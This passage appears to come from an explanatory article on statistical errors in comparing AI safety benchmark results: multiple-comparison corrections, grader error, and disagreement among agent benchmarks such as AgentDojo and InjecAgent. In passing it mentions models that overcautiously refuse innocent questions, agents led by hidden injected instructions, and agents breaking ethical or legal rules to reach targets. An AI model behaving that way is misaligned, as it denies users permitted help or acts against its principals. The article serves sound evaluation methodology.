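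Truong and colleagues also show that a program can help to find faulty items. On a valid item, models that do well overall should do better than models that do badly. The program flags items that break this pattern, and experts then review them. On nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. The method needs scores from many models, so it wouldn't work with only A and B. It also assumes that the benchmark measures a single ability. On a safety benchmark it could miss the innocent questions, because an overcautious model refuses these along with everything else. Such a model would score high both overall and on the faulty items, so the program might not flag them.

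### Many comparisons, few reported

Suppose A and B are equally safe and their developer compares them on 20 unrelated benchmarks, using a valid test at the 5% level each time. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the chance of at least one that favours A is about 40%. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will see a properly conducted test with a p-value below 0.05.

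The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the benchmarks overlap. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. It gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. Both corrections make real differences harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of passing the 0.0025 threshold, a difference must be about 38% larger than at 0.05. The p-value of 0.017 for A and B would fail Bonferroni's correction if it were one of three comparisons.

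In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested whether pairs of benchmarks rank models alike, and applied Holm's correction to the six p-values. The smallest was 0.016, which would have been significant on its own but was above the corrected threshold of 0.05/6, or about 0.008, so they did not claim a relationship.

They could make this correction because they knew how many tests they had run, which readers of a published comparison often don't know. In an audit of 628 papers, *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that fewer than one in four stated whether the authors had run the evaluation more than once. Readers therefore usually couldn't tell whether authors had hidden unfavourable results, though this isn't evidence that they had.

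### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Li and colleagues' main question, in May 2026, was whether different safety benchmarks for AI agents agree about which models are safe. They compared 12 models on four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks for a user
- AgentDojo, described above
- InjecAgent, another test of hidden instructions
- ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to reach a target

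Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically. For unrelated rankings on four benchmarks, W would average 0.25. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). They conclude that a model's safety profile depends heavily on the benchmark.

The conclusion is plausible, but a high p-value from only 11 models is weak support for it. InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing to the ranking, since 10 of the 11 models scored zero.

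The AgentDojo scores are a bigger concern. Li and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 40% against Grok 4.20, which was the least safe of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks. Other AgentDojo results are much lower. Inspect Evals reports 8.5% for the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *On Task, Off Track* (2026) found rates of 0% to 2.2% on a first attempt for seven models, including Claude Opus 5. The scale may have been reversed, so that 100% means every attack failed, but nobody has confirmed this.

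If so, W rises from 0.19 with the AgentDojo column as published to 0.56 with it reversed, and the p-value falls to about 0.01, when recalculated from the rounded scores with an allowance for ties. Much of that agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe on all four benchmarks. A reversed scale would also produce the similar model rankings across AgentDojo's workspaces, such as banking and travel, that Li and colleagues cite as evidence that the scores are genuine. Like the other errors in this section, a reversal would leave the variances and the independence of the scores unchanged.

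Some of the disagreement doesn't depend on AgentDojo. Attacks in InjecAgent succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick 42% of the time and never against Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ODCV-Bench, Gemini broke the rules in 45% of runs and Llama in 16%. Both differences are significant, and the ODCV-Bench difference still has a p-value of about 0.003 if the two versions of each scenario count as one observation. So two valid tests lead to opposite conclusions about which model is safer.

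*On Task, Off Track* found a similar reversal when it changed only the attacker's goal. On language tasks, attacks aimed at a harmful answer succeeded least often against Claude Opus 5, at 4.1%, but attacks aimed at a merely incorrect answer succeeded against it 19.2% of the time. Those attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.6%.

A test on one benchmark supports a claim about items like those in the benchmark. To say that Gemini 3.1 Pro is safer overall than Llama 4 Maverick, someone has to decide how to weigh resistance to hidden instructions against following rules under pressure. That weighting depends on what the model will be used for, and a significance test can't determine it.

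### Adding these questions to a workflow

The five design questions already cover whether both models had the same grader, prompt and settings, which would catch most unequal conditions. They would miss the first example here, because A and B did have the same grader. A defender of guided workflows could reply that the list can be extended to cover all of these errors, but that would take more specific questions.

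| Problem | Question | What an answer requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader error | How often is the grader wrong on each model? | Human labels for a sample of each model's responses |
| Unequal conditions | Did both models have the same prompts, tools and number of attempts? | Records of the settings |
| Different definitions | What counts as one success? | The exact rule each study used, or a rerun |
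| Faulty items | Would a failure on this item really be unsafe? | Expert review |
| Selective reporting | How many comparisons did the evaluators plan and run? | A list written before testing |
| Disagreement between benchmarks | What kind of safety does the claim cover? | A narrower claim, or more benchmarks |

Software could answer the second question by comparing the two configuration files. Most of the other questions need evidence that isn't in the scores or the settings. The workflow would then be checking whether the scores measure what the claim is about (validity), rather than whether the conditions of a statistical test are met. It would also need a person with the knowledge and authority to reject a benchmark item or narrow a claim.

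A check for grader error can also be falsely reassuring. If people checked 100 safe responses from each of A and B, they would expect to find about one wrongly flagged for A and eight for B. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.035 for that result, so a slightly smaller sample could easily miss the problem. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's performance on each model and the difference between them. In the mathematics example, the 95% interval for that difference included zero, but the raw scores still showed a significant gap between two models that were nearly tied.

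The questions are most useful before the evaluation begins. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless evaluators kept very detailed records. They had to run new experiments for their own study because existing logs were not detailed enough.
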